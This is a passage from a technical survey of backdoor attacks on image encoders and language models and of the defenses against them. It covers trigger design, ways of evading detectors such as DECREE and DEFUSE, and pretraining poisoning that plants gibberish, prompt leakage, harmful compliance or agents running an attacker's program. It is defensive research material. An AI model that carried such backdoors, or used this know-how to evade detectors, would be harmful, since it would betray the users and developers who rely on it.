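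Across nine combinations of encoder and task, the average similarity between triggered images was 0.39 with DRUPE and 0.96 with BadEncoder. Their relative distance from the clean images was 0.8 with DRUPE and 12.3 with BadEncoder. Average attack success was slightly lower with DRUPE (97.7% compared with 99.0%), as was accuracy (80.5% compared with 81.3%). The difference in success was larger on CLIP with written class names (91.4% compared with 99.5%). DECREE detected none of the ten DRUPE encoders tested.

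Tao and colleagues also estimate the odds of detection. If the attacker used $k$ references and a scanner needs $m$ images that all end up near the same one, the probability that $m$ randomly chosen images qualify is about $(1/k)^{m-1}$. With 3 references and 15 images, that is about 1 in 5 million. The real odds of detection are higher, because the images don't all have to share a reference. In their own test, DECREE found nine of ten encoders when 80% of its images shared one. But the defender would first have to find images that share a reference, and when Tao and colleagues tried to do so by clustering clean images, detection accuracy was only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

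DRUPE also works fairly well with poor reference images. Three randomly chosen references gave an average success rate of 96%, and three deliberately atypical ones still gave 68%.

### Triggers that people can't see

BadEncoder and DRUPE both use a visible patch. With the CIFAR-10 encoder and the traffic-sign task, the patch, a white square, had to cover about a tenth of the picture to work well. Researchers had already developed nearly invisible triggers for supervised classifiers, such as a slight warping of the image, but these mostly fail on encoders. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) combined BadEncoder with four subtler triggers, including photo filters and the colour-frequency trigger from CTRL. Average success rates ranged from 11% to 29%, and only two of the 24 combinations of trigger, encoder and task exceeded 50%.

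They attribute this to contrastive training, which teaches an encoder to ignore small changes in colour and appearance by treating two altered copies of an image as the same thing. The encoder therefore also ignores a trigger that resembles these alterations. They prove that nobody can plant a backdoor in a perfectly trained encoder if the trigger is one of the training augmentations, because such an encoder gives the image the same embedding with and without the trigger. A supplier can retrain the encoder until it is no longer perfect in this sense, so the theorem explains why these triggers are hard to plant but doesn't rule them out in practice.

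The INACTIVE attack trains a network to add a trigger that looks unlike any augmentation. One loss term increases the difference in hue, saturation and brightness between triggered and augmented images, and another keeps the triggered image close to the original. The encoder learns the trigger at the same time. INACTIVE succeeded 99.1% of the time on average across six combinations of encoder and task, and the classifiers kept their accuracy. On Google's ImageNet encoder, average success was 98.7%. The attacker has to know which augmentations the encoder was trained with, which is easy for the original supplier and harder for a third party if the supplier hasn't published them.

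*GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses a different trigger for each image. A network hides the same message in every image as faint noise, but the noise depends on the image, so a defender can't look for one repeated pattern. The attacker then trains the encoder with BadEncoder's three loss terms.

| Encoder | Task | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, GhostEncoder | Attack success |
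|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 76.1% | 76.3% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 81.8% | 64.9% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 61.7% | 56.0% | 24.4% |
| STL10 | CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 85.0% | 90.3% |
| STL10 | GTSRB | 76.8% | 70.5% | 67.2% |
| STL10 | SVHN | 54.7% | 50.6% | 27.8% |

The attack preserves accuracy, as Wang, Yin and colleagues say, but only when the downstream pictures resemble the training data. With one encoder, accuracy on traffic signs fell by 17 points. On SVHN, the attack succeeded little more often than the trigger did on a clean encoder, where it already produced the target digit about 20% of the time. Their comparison with BadEncoder also needs some caution, because they report only 23% success for BadEncoder with the STL10 encoder on SVHN, whereas Jia and colleagues and Tao and colleagues both obtained about 98%.

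*DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) combines individual triggers with DRUPE's approach. One network generates a faint trigger for each image, and the attacker trains the encoder to match the mean, variance and overall distribution of triggered embeddings to those of clean ones.

### Image-text models and text encoders

Customers may fine-tune an image-text model on clean pairs, which can weaken a backdoor. BadCLIP is designed to survive this fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) describes it as a "dual-embedding-guided" attack. The attacker designs the trigger so that triggered images lie close both to a caption naming the target class and to real photographs of that class. Fine-tuning on clean pairs keeps those photographs near their captions, so the triggered images may stay there too.

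Text encoders allow an attack that doesn't need a reference input. Encoders such as BERT summarise a sentence in one vector, which the downstream classifier uses. The attacker can train the encoder to output a fixed vector whenever a certain word appears, without knowing what the classifier will be for. Jia and colleagues contrast their attack with an earlier one on language models that required part of the customer's training data. The fixed-vector attack doesn't require that data either.

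The attacker can't choose the label in advance, but can use several triggers with different vectors. Suppose one trigger produces the vector (1, 0) and another (−1, 0), and a customer trains a classifier that calls a review positive if $w \cdot v > 0$, where $v$ is the review's vector and $w$ holds the classifier's weights. If $w = (0.3, −0.8)$, the scores are 0.3 and −0.3, so the first trigger gives "positive" and the second "negative". Other weights might swap the labels, but the two triggers would still give opposite labels unless the first weight were zero. The attacker can try both triggers on the finished classifier to see which label each one gives. A classifier with a large constant term could give both the same label, so using more triggers improves the odds that at least one gives the label the attacker wants.

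### Compared with contributing data

An attacker who trains the encoder has far more access than one who only contributes training data, like the attacker in Li and colleagues' CTRL. The success rates below come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, which used encoders trained with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam.

| | Contributor of data | Supplier of the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | A small share of the training images or captions | All the encoder's weights |
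| Depends on | How the victim trains the encoder | Whether the customer keeps the encoder mostly unchanged |
| Attack success | CTRL 62% to 85%, BLTO 85% to 95% | INACTIVE at least 99.99% |
| Can reach | Anyone who trains on the data | Anyone who uses that copy of the encoder |
| Leaves for inspection | Poisoned data and the trained encoder | The encoder |

The gap in success is smaller for the newest data-only attack, Noisy Alignment. Chen and colleagues report that it improves on earlier data-only attacks by 1 to 46 percentage points on ImageNet-100, and Dai and colleagues measured a success rate of at least 88% on CIFAR-10. Only some data-only attacks need the downstream data to match the training data, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues say this of data-only attacks in general. CorruptEncoder, for example, also worked on pet breeds and flowers after poisoning ImageNet-100.

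A more lasting disadvantage for the contributor is that the attack depends on the training method. Saha and colleagues argue that their patch attack shouldn't work against methods that don't match two views of an image, such as Jigsaw, which trains an encoder to reassemble shuffled pieces of an image, and RotNet, which trains one to detect how far an image has been rotated. BadEncoder's loss uses only the encoder's outputs, so in principle it should work however the encoder was trained.

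Neither attacker is clearly easier to detect. DECREE found all ten encoders that Tao and colleagues backdoored with Carlini and Terzis's false captions, as it did with BadEncoder. Chen and colleagues, however, report that existing detectors struggle with Noisy Alignment. A supplier who republishes someone else's encoder does take an additional risk, because a customer can compare the file with the original. Customers can avoid such a supplier by downloading CLIP directly from OpenAI, but this wouldn't protect them if someone had poisoned CLIP's training data.

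## What protects against a backdoored encoder?

Most backdoor defenses for classifiers look for a suspicious class or for poisoned images that differ noticeably from clean ones. An encoder has no classes, and contrastive training tends to make poisoned images hard to tell apart from the rest.

### Why classifier defenses miss

Li and colleagues planted backdoors in supervised and contrastive models with similar clean accuracy, then measured this mixing. For each clean image of the target class, they found the nearest neighbours in a pool with as many poisoned images as clean images from each class. The entanglement ratio is the share of those neighbours that is poisoned. In the supervised models, poisoned images were about as common among the neighbours as images from an unrelated class. In a contrastive model trained with MoCo on CIFAR-100, poisoned images made up about 31% of the neighbours,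 roughly the same share as clean images of the target class.

A supervised network can learn the attacker's rule from the trigger alone. In a contrastive attack, the image's content ties a poisoned image to the target class, and the trigger ties poisoned images to one another. Tests with larger triggers support this explanation. A supervised attack kept working as the patch grew, but with SimCLR the success rate rose from 10% with a one-pixel patch to 57% with a 5 × 5 patch, then fell to 0.1% with a 10 × 10 patch, probably because the trigger drowned out the content.

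Li and colleagues then ran several classifier defenses on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a change to the image's frequency spectrum, except in the fourth row.

| Defense | What it looks for | Supervised attack | Contrastive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Images whose loss falls quickly | Finds 92.8% of poisoned images | Finds 2.4% |
| SCAn | A class made up of two groups | Finds 66.5% | Finds 28.0% |
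| Neural Cleanse | A class with an unusually small trigger | Score of 1.47 | Score of 0.72 |
| Neural Cleanse, patch trigger | A class with an unusually small trigger | Score of 4.57 | Score of 1.09 |
| Fine-pruning | Neurons that clean images don't activate | Attack fails after pruning about 240 neurons | Attack success and accuracy fall together |

Anti-Backdoor Learning set aside 1% of the images and found only 2.4% of the poisoned ones, which is little better than guessing. STRIP caught 1.1% of triggered images at a false alarm rate of 1%, which is no better. Activation clustering relies on the target class splitting into two clusters, but it rated a clean class as more suspicious than the target.

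Neural Cleanse only flags scores above 2, so it also missed the frequency trigger in the supervised model. The patch scores are therefore better evidence that contrastive training itself causes a problem.

### Cleaning the training data

Although poisoned images sit among the target class, Li and colleagues noticed that triggered images lie closer to one another than clean images do. They used DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, to find the densest clusters of embeddings, and deleted the images in them. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones. An encoder retrained on the rest had an attack success rate of 13.3%, close to chance, and an accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 82.1% before.

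A stricter definition of a cluster kept nearly all the clean images but also about 100 of the 500 poisoned ones, and the attack still succeeded 43.8% of the time. Another algorithm, OPTICS, found 99.6% of the poisoned images without flagging any clean ones, but it took 1.5 hours, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN.

PatchSearch, which Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, introduced, looks for the trigger itself. It needs no labels and no trusted data:

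1. The defender trains an encoder on the suspect data and groups the images into 1,000 clusters, which stand in for classes.
2. For a given image, the defender finds the patch that most influences which cluster the image belongs to.
3. The defender pastes this patch onto 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the same cluster. A patch of cat fur should move few of them, while a trigger should move many.
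4. The defender scores two images per cluster, drops the least suspicious quarter of the clusters and repeats until none are left. This covers about 6% of the data.
5. The 20 highest-scoring patches serve as examples for training a classifier, which then searches the whole dataset for similar patches.
6. The defender deletes every image the classifier flags and trains a new encoder.

On ImageNet-100 with the patch attack of Saha and colleagues, PatchSearch found 98% to 99% of the poisoned images. About half of the images it deleted were clean, but poisoned images are so rare that this removed less than 1% of the clean data. On a dataset with no poison, it deleted about 5% of the images, and accuracy fell only slightly.

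The table shows results for a vision transformer trained with MoCo v3 on data that was 0.5% poisoned. During training, i-CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, which discourages the encoder from relying on any single small region.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 34.5% |
| i-CutMix | 75.6% | 4.9% |
| PatchSearch | 70.2% | 0.8% |
| Both | 75.2% | 0.4% |

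i-CutMix is an attractive first step because it improves accuracy, but it doesn't identify the poisoned images, so it can't help a developer trace their source. PatchSearch also compares well with an earlier defense by Saha and colleagues, which distils the suspect encoder into a new one using trusted images. Even with a quarter of the dataset as trusted data, that defense gave a clean accuracy of 44.6%, compared with 49.4% for PatchSearch, with similar protection.

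PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the object in the picture, so it isn't designed for triggers that cover the whole image. It can also miss a weak attack. When an attack on a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2 succeeded 14% of the time, Tejankar and colleagues had to filter the data using a different model that learned the backdoor more readily. PatchSearch cut the success rate of a stronger attack, with five copies of the trigger in each poisoned image, from about 40% to under 1%.

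*ASSET* (2023) doesn't depend on the trigger's shape. The defender fine-tunes a model to lower its loss on known clean images and raise it on the suspect data. For clean images in the suspect data, the two effects roughly cancel, so the poisoned ones stand out. Its supervised tests cover seven attacks with poisoning rates from 0.05% to 10%. Chen, Gui and colleagues object in *DEFUSE* (2026) that *ASSET* needs clean images from the same distribution as the training data, which a developer who collects images from the web may not have.

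For CLIP-type models, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) scores each image by how isolated it is in the embedding space. One of its scores, the simplified local outlier factor, compares the distance from an image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour with the same distance for each of its neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}.$$

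If an image's $k$-th nearest neighbour is 0.6 away and its neighbours' own $k$-th nearest neighbours are 0.3 away, its score is 2. The images with the highest scores are suspected of being poisoned. The method searches for neighbours only within a random batch of the data, which keeps it fast.

Poisoned images are isolated here but tightly packed in Li and colleagues' tests, possibly because the number of poisoned images being compared differs. Clustering a whole dataset brings hundreds of them together, whereas a random batch may contain very few.

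Chen, Gui and colleagues tested this method on data that was 1% poisoned, allowing it to delete up to 10% of the images. Against Carlini and Terzis's false captions, it found 93.8% of the poisoned images and cut attack success from 95.2% to 2.1%. Against the patch attack on an image-only encoder, it found only 8.5% of the poisoned images, about what random deletion would find. PatchSearch found 98.3% of them in the patch attack but only 26.9% in the false-caption attack.

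### Scanning a finished encoder

A customer who downloads an encoder usually can't inspect its training data. DECREE, by Feng and colleagues, adapts trigger inversion to this case. It searches for a patch that gives all images nearly the same embedding, rather than one that produces a particular label. BadEncoder and similar attacks move every triggered image toward the same point, so a small patch should be enough to do this in a backdoored encoder.

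Let $t$ be a pattern and $m$ a mask that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. If $x'$ is the image $x$ after this change, the search solves

$$\min_{m,t}\ \lVert m \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\left(f(x'_p), f(x'_q)\right) > 0.99,$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $N$ the number of images in a batch. DECREE then divides the size of the patch by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a patch of size 172 gives 0.056 and the scanner flags the encoder. A patch of size 430 gives 0.14, and the encoder passes.

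To scan an encoder with DECREE, the defender needs its weights and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can come from a different dataset. Scanning a small encoder takes 15 to 20 seconds. In tests by Feng and colleagues, DECREE caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of 111 clean ones. The three it missed came from an attack that uses false captions. This attack pulls triggered images toward many different sentences, so they cluster less tightly.

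These results apply to strong attacks with a small visible patch. For attacks that use a target image, Feng and colleagues included only encoders where the backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. In further tests, DECREE detected CorruptEncoder, with a score of about 0.08, but missed CTRL and the patch attack of Saha and colleagues, which each scored about 0.23. CTRL's trigger covers the whole image, and the patch attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

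Feng and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that penalises triggered images for having similar embeddings. With a light penalty, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, and DECREE still detected it. With a heavier penalty, the attack evaded DECREE, but its success rate fell to 69.9%. They concluded that an attacker would find it hard to evade detection while keeping a high success rate, but DRUPE later did both by spreading the triggered images across the target class.

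An attacker can also hide the backdoor until the customer fine-tunes the encoder. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor and suppress it before release, and the customer's own training on clean data then revives it. DECREE flagged none of the five encoders, before or after fine-tuning. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the fine-tuned models but identified the wrong classes. These tests used a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, so they aren't direct evidence about self-supervised encoders. In separate tests on five CLIP models, a specialised scanner, CLIP-Inspector, found the backdoor in all five and cut attack success to 2.15%, with a clean accuracy of 95.07%.

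### Repairing the encoder

A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without retraining from scratch. Li and colleagues tested a pruning method that needs no data. It uses the weights to compute how strongly each channel of the network could react to a change in its input, then deletes channels whose value exceeds $\mu + u\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread for that layer. At $u = 2.4$, attack success fell to 14.3%, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, to 80.4%. The value of $u$ has to be fairly precise, since the useful range was 2.2 to 3.0, compared with 1.8 to 6.5 for a supervised model. Pruning also cut attack success from 43.8% to 12.6% after the strict clustering filter had left 100 poisoned images behind.

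Three other methods use data in different ways:

- **SSL-Cleanse** (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) groups embeddings into clusters, searches for a trigger for each cluster as Neural Cleanse does for each class, and trains the encoder to ignore any trigger it finds. This depends on the attacker's target showing up as a cluster.
- **CleanCLIP** fine-tunes an image-text model on clean pairs. As well as matching images to captions, it matches altered copies of the same image and altered copies of the same caption. The extra training gives the image encoder a reason to place images by their content, which weakens the link between the trigger and the false captions.
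- **Mudjacking** starts from an attack that someone has already caught. Given a misclassified image with the trigger and a clean reference image, the defender locates the trigger and adjusts the weights so that the image's embedding returns to where it belongs, while other embeddings stay in place.

*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) introduces MIMIC, which trains a replacement encoder to copy the suspect one. The replacement starts from random weights, so it doesn't inherit the backdoor directly. Copying everything would transfer the backdoor, so MIMIC estimates which layers hold benign knowledge by measuring the mutual information between each layer and the final embedding (how much one reveals about the other). MIMIC needs less than 5% of the clean data. It greatly reduced the success of two attacks and outperformed seven other repair methods.

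Repairs may not last if the customer trains the encoder further. Jin and colleagues tested three repairs on their dormant backdoor. Without any repair, the backdoor succeeded 87% of the time after fine-tuning on satellite images.

| Repair before the customer fine-tunes | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 87.1% |
| MARTINI | 81.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 60.5% |
| MIMIC, with a pruned encoder as reference | 47.5% |
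| MIMIC, with a clean encoder as reference | 19.9% |

Right after MIMIC's repair, the attack succeeded less than 4% of the time, so a defender who tested then would have thought the backdoor was gone. Repairing the fine-tuned model didn't fully solve the problem either. Fine-pruning cut attack success to 20% but also cut accuracy from 93% to 62%. More training on clean data restored the accuracy but raised attack success to 48%. MIMIC did better on fine-tuned models, where attack success rose back to only 6.7% if the defender had a clean reference.

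Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor that wasn't designed to survive it. When Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on the downstream task instead of training only a classifier on top, the patch attack's success rate fell from 34.5% to 13.9%.

### Checking images while the encoder is in use

Some defenses check each incoming image without changing the encoder. When a photograph of a dog contains the trigger, a backdoored encoder maps it to an embedding that belongs to the target class, say bananas. If a second network can turn the embedding back into a picture, the result should show a banana, and the mismatch with the original photograph should reveal the trigger.

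DeDe (Hou, Li and Yao, 2025) trains a decoder to reconstruct an image from its embedding, then compares the reconstruction with the original pixel by pixel. An embedding alone holds too little detail for a faithful copy, so the decoder also receives information from a partly hidden version of the image. Chen, Gui and colleagues argue that this extra information undermines detection, because the decoder can reconstruct the image from the visible parts and ignore the suspicious embedding. With a small trigger on 32 × 32 traffic signs, DeDe's AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) fell to 0.82, although the attack still worked 96% of the time.

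DeDe's inventors used images of 64 × 64 pixels. When Chen, Gui and colleagues tried it on 224 × 224 images, it did little better than guessing against most of the seven attacks they tested. They had a competing method of their own, but Jin and colleagues also found that DeDe's detection was near random and that it rejected 79% to 89% of clean images.

DEFUSE drops the requirement for an exact copy. The defender fine-tunes a public image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to draw a picture from the suspect encoder's embedding, using clean images. A second encoder, DINOv2, then judges whether the original and the drawing show the same kind of thing. If $f$ is the suspect encoder, $G$ the generator and $\phi$ the second encoder, the score is

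$$s(x) = \cos\left(\phi(x),\, \phi(G(f(x)))\right),$$

and the defender flags the image if the score is below a threshold, by default 0.1. Comparing meaning instead of pixels matters because the generator may draw the same dog in a different pose. Against false captions, the AUC was 0.997 with DINOv2 and 0.735 with pixel distances.

To use DEFUSE, a defender only needs to be able to request embeddings from the encoder, and doesn't need its weights or any poisoned examples. Across seven attacks, including BadEncoder, DRUPE and BadCLIP, DEFUSE caught between 75.5% (for CTRL) and 98.0% (for false captions) of triggered images. Between 77% and 92% of the images it flagged had a trigger. About half of the test images appear to have been triggered, so these figures imply that it also flagged roughly 8% to 23% of clean images.

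Most of DEFUSE's alarms would be false if triggers are rare, as with PolicyGuard. If 100 of 10,000 images contained a BadEncoder trigger, DEFUSE would flag about 93 of them and about 1,700 clean images.

DEFUSE can also clean training data, and Chen, Gui and colleagues found a way around this problem in that setting. When 1% of the data was poisoned and at most 10% could be deleted, DEFUSE found only 44% of the poisoned images in the patch attack. They then borrowed PatchSearch's idea of training a classifier on the most suspicious images, with the help of 10,000 clean ones. This found 99.8% of the poisoned images and cut attack success from 51.2% to 0.1%, with no loss of accuracy.

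An adaptive attacker can add a faint pattern to each triggered image to make the drawing resemble the original more closely. This cut DEFUSE's AUC to 0.78, but adding random noise to the images brought it back up to 0.90. Poisoning the generator's training data with 30,000 triggered images, about 3% of the total, had little effect on detection.

### Comparing the suspect encoder with others

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, compare embeddings directly, without drawing a picture. Their method builds on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models trained independently come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. If several encoders normally agree on which images are alike, an image on which one encoder disagrees with the others is suspicious. The method works like this:

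1. The defender runs clean images through the suspect encoder and through trusted reference encoders, by default DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP.
2. A small network learns to tell matched sets of embeddings, which come from one image, from mismatched sets, in which the suspect encoder's embedding comes from a different image. This requires no poisoned examples.
3. When the encoder is in use, the network scores each image by how badly the embeddings fit together. Chen, Dong and colleagues call this score the energy.
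4. A second network can replace a suspicious embedding with one that fits the references.

The network first converts all embeddings into a common form. With $h$ for the suspect encoder's converted embedding and $h_1, \dots, h_K$ for those of the $K$ references, the energy $E$ satisfies

$$-E = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h, h_k) + \beta,$$

where training sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = -5$. An average similarity of 0.8 gives an energy of −3, which the network treats as a 95% chance of a match. A similarity of 0.2 gives an energy of 3 and a 5% chance.

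Chen, Dong and colleagues prove that, for an ideal network, the average energy of mismatched sets exceeds that of matched sets by at least the mutual information between the suspect and reference embeddings. If the gap is $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ measures how much energies vary, a threshold halfway between the two averages has an error rate of at most $e^{-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2}$ in each direction. This bound is 13.5% for a gap of $4\kappa$ and 0.03% for a gap of $8\kappa$.

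The proof covers randomly mismatched images, but a trigger always moves images toward one target. If the target is a malamute and the picture shows a husky, the embeddings may still match quite well, and the theorem does not apply to that case.

In tests of seven attacks on an image-only encoder, the average AUC was 0.94. Replacing the embeddings cut average attack success from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. For two attacks on CLIP, the AUC was 0.95 and attack success fell to zero. Noisy Alignment was the hardest attack to stop. It still succeeded 18.2% of the time, though training the two networks together cut this to 4.2%. The defense was weaker against adversarial examples, which still succeeded 36.3% of the time.

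Clean accuracy on the image-only encoder rose slightly, to 77.5%, which suggests that the replacement embeddings contain useful information from the references. A developer who trusts DINOv2 could also use it in place of the suspect encoder. The defense makes more sense when the suspect encoder is specialised or the developer has already built other software around its embeddings.

The table compares the main detection methods. The figures come from different tests, so they don't rank the defenses.

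| Defense | What the defender needs | Attacks tested | Detection and false alarms | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density clustering | The training data | Frequency trigger | 97% of poisoned images, 10% of clean ones | Sensitive to its settings |
| PatchSearch | The training data | Patch on the target class | 98% to 99% of poisoned images, under 1% of clean ones | False captions |
| Local outlier scores | The image-text pairs and a model trained on them | False captions | 94% of poisoned images, deleting up to 10% of the data | Attacks on image-only encoders |
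| DECREE | The weights and about 1,000 images | BadEncoder, false captions | 330 of 333 backdoored encoders, 2 of 111 clean ones | CTRL, DRUPE, dormant backdoors |
| DEFUSE | Embeddings, clean images, an image generator and a second encoder | Seven attacks | 76% to 98% of triggered images, roughly 8% to 23% of clean ones | False alarms when triggers are rare |
| Platonic Defense | Embeddings, clean images and trusted encoders | Nine attacks | Average AUC of 0.94 to 0.95 | Compromised references |

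### If the trusted encoder has a backdoor too

DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense both rely on a second encoder that the defender believes is clean. If DINOv2 had a backdoor with the same trigger and target as the suspect encoder, DEFUSE would probably fail. Given a photograph of a dog with the trigger, the suspect encoder would produce the embedding of a banana, and the generator would turn that embedding into an image of a banana. DINOv2 would also represent the original photograph as a banana, so the two images would match. A backdoor in DINOv2 with a different trigger wouldn't help the attacker, because it would stay inactive.

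Chen, Dong and colleagues tested the Platonic Defense against an attacker who knows the defense and has access to the reference encoders. They used four reference encoders, adding AIMv2 and VLM2Vec to the usual two.

| Compromised references | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0% |
| DINOv2 | 59.0% | 0% |
| AIMv2 | 59.6% | 0% |
| VLM2Vec | 60.0% | 0% |
| SigLIP2 | 32.7% | 25.7% |
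| DINOv2 and AIMv2 | 49.5% | 0% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 4.3% | 70.3% |
| DINOv2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec | 34.9% | 3.9% |
| All four | 0% | 100% |

The defense depends so heavily on SigLIP2 that compromising it alone did more damage than compromising the other three reference encoders together. The default version uses only SigLIP2 and DINOv2, so it would probably be more fragile than the version tested here. The loss of clean accuracy is surprising, since a backdoored reference should behave normally on clean images. The test may therefore overstate how much a real backdoor would disrupt ordinary use, and how easily the developer would notice it.

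An attacker may be able to compromise several references without breaking into several organisations. Encoders from different suppliers often train on images from the same web pages, so one set of poisoned images could plant the same backdoor in more than one of them. Using references trained on different kinds of data should make this harder. For example, a false caption can mislead SigLIP2 but not DINOv2, which learns from images alone.

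## Do these backdoors carry over to language models?

Large language models go through self-supervised learning first and reinforcement learning later, so an attacker can try to plant a backdoor in either. In pretraining, the model reads text and learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. It minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The text supplies its own answers, so developers can train on trillions of tokens from the web without labelling anything. This helps an attacker too. Someone who poisons unlabelled images has to get the training method to link the trigger to the target, but the author of a web page writes both the trigger and the text that follows it.

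Developers then tune the model on example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and usually finish with reinforcement learning. The model is now the policy. Its state is the text so far, its actions are the tokens it writes, and it typically receives a reward when the response is complete. The reward can come from two places:

- **Human feedback.** People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Its score is the reward.
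- **Checked answers.** A program tests whether a response is right, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running the code that the model wrote.

### How many documents an attacker needs

If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount. The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

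The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model's training data included over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model's, but this gave it no extra protection.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Carlini and Terzis had found a similar pattern with captioned images, although their weaker attack became less effective as the dataset grew.

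Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, so the figure of 250 may not apply to other behaviours. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

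### What survives later tuning

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had already studied poisoned models through the later stages of training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), both on clean data. DPO trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

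| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survives, in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating the private prompt | Yes | Survives, and leaks more than a hand-written attack in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect on safety |
| Favouring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Survives |

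The last behaviour affects every user who asks about the subject, so it isn't a backdoor. The harmful-request attack could have failed for at least two reasons. Safety tuning directly trains models to refuse such requests, whereas nothing in the clean data discourages gibberish after a rare phrase. The models may also have been too weak to learn the behaviour, since the trigger often made them incoherent.

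The gibberish attack survived even when Zhang and colleagues poisoned only 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens. It did not clearly survive at 0.0001%, or about 100,000 tokens. This roughly agrees with Souly and colleagues' results, where 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) were too few and 250 were enough.

Neither experiment included reinforcement learning, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) added it in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poisoned, and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker. After pretraining, they used only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checked answers.

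In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor's success rate barely changed across these stages. It was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. At the end of training, the rate was 51.9% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The poisoned agents did ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones and almost never ran the malicious command without the trigger.

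In these figures, an attack counts as successful if the agent issues the command at least once in 32 tries. An agent that issued the command in 8% of independent tries would score 93% on this measure. An 8% rate is still a serious risk for an agent in constant use, but these figures aren't comparable with success rates from single attempts.

Success depended heavily on the trigger. The high figures are for an ordinary-looking file path that could appear in a user's own request. When the trigger was a rare string of characters hidden in the material for an unrelated task, the attack succeeded only 10.5% of the time in the largest model. Hu and colleagues also tried the rare-string attack with far fewer poisoned documents, 2,500, and the agent issued the command in 1.4% of cases. Since 2,500 is ten times the number of documents that reliably produced gibberish, the number needed evidently depends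 on what the attacker wants the model to do.

### Poisoned human feedback

An attacker who works as an annotator can poison the reward. In *TrojDRL* and similar attacks on game-playing agents, the attacker writes false rewards directly, but an annotator can only influence the model that computes the rewards. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested this attack on LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their attacker writes harmful requests that contain a secret word and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one.

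The reward model gives each response $x$ to a prompt $p$ a score $r(p, x)$. Training minimises

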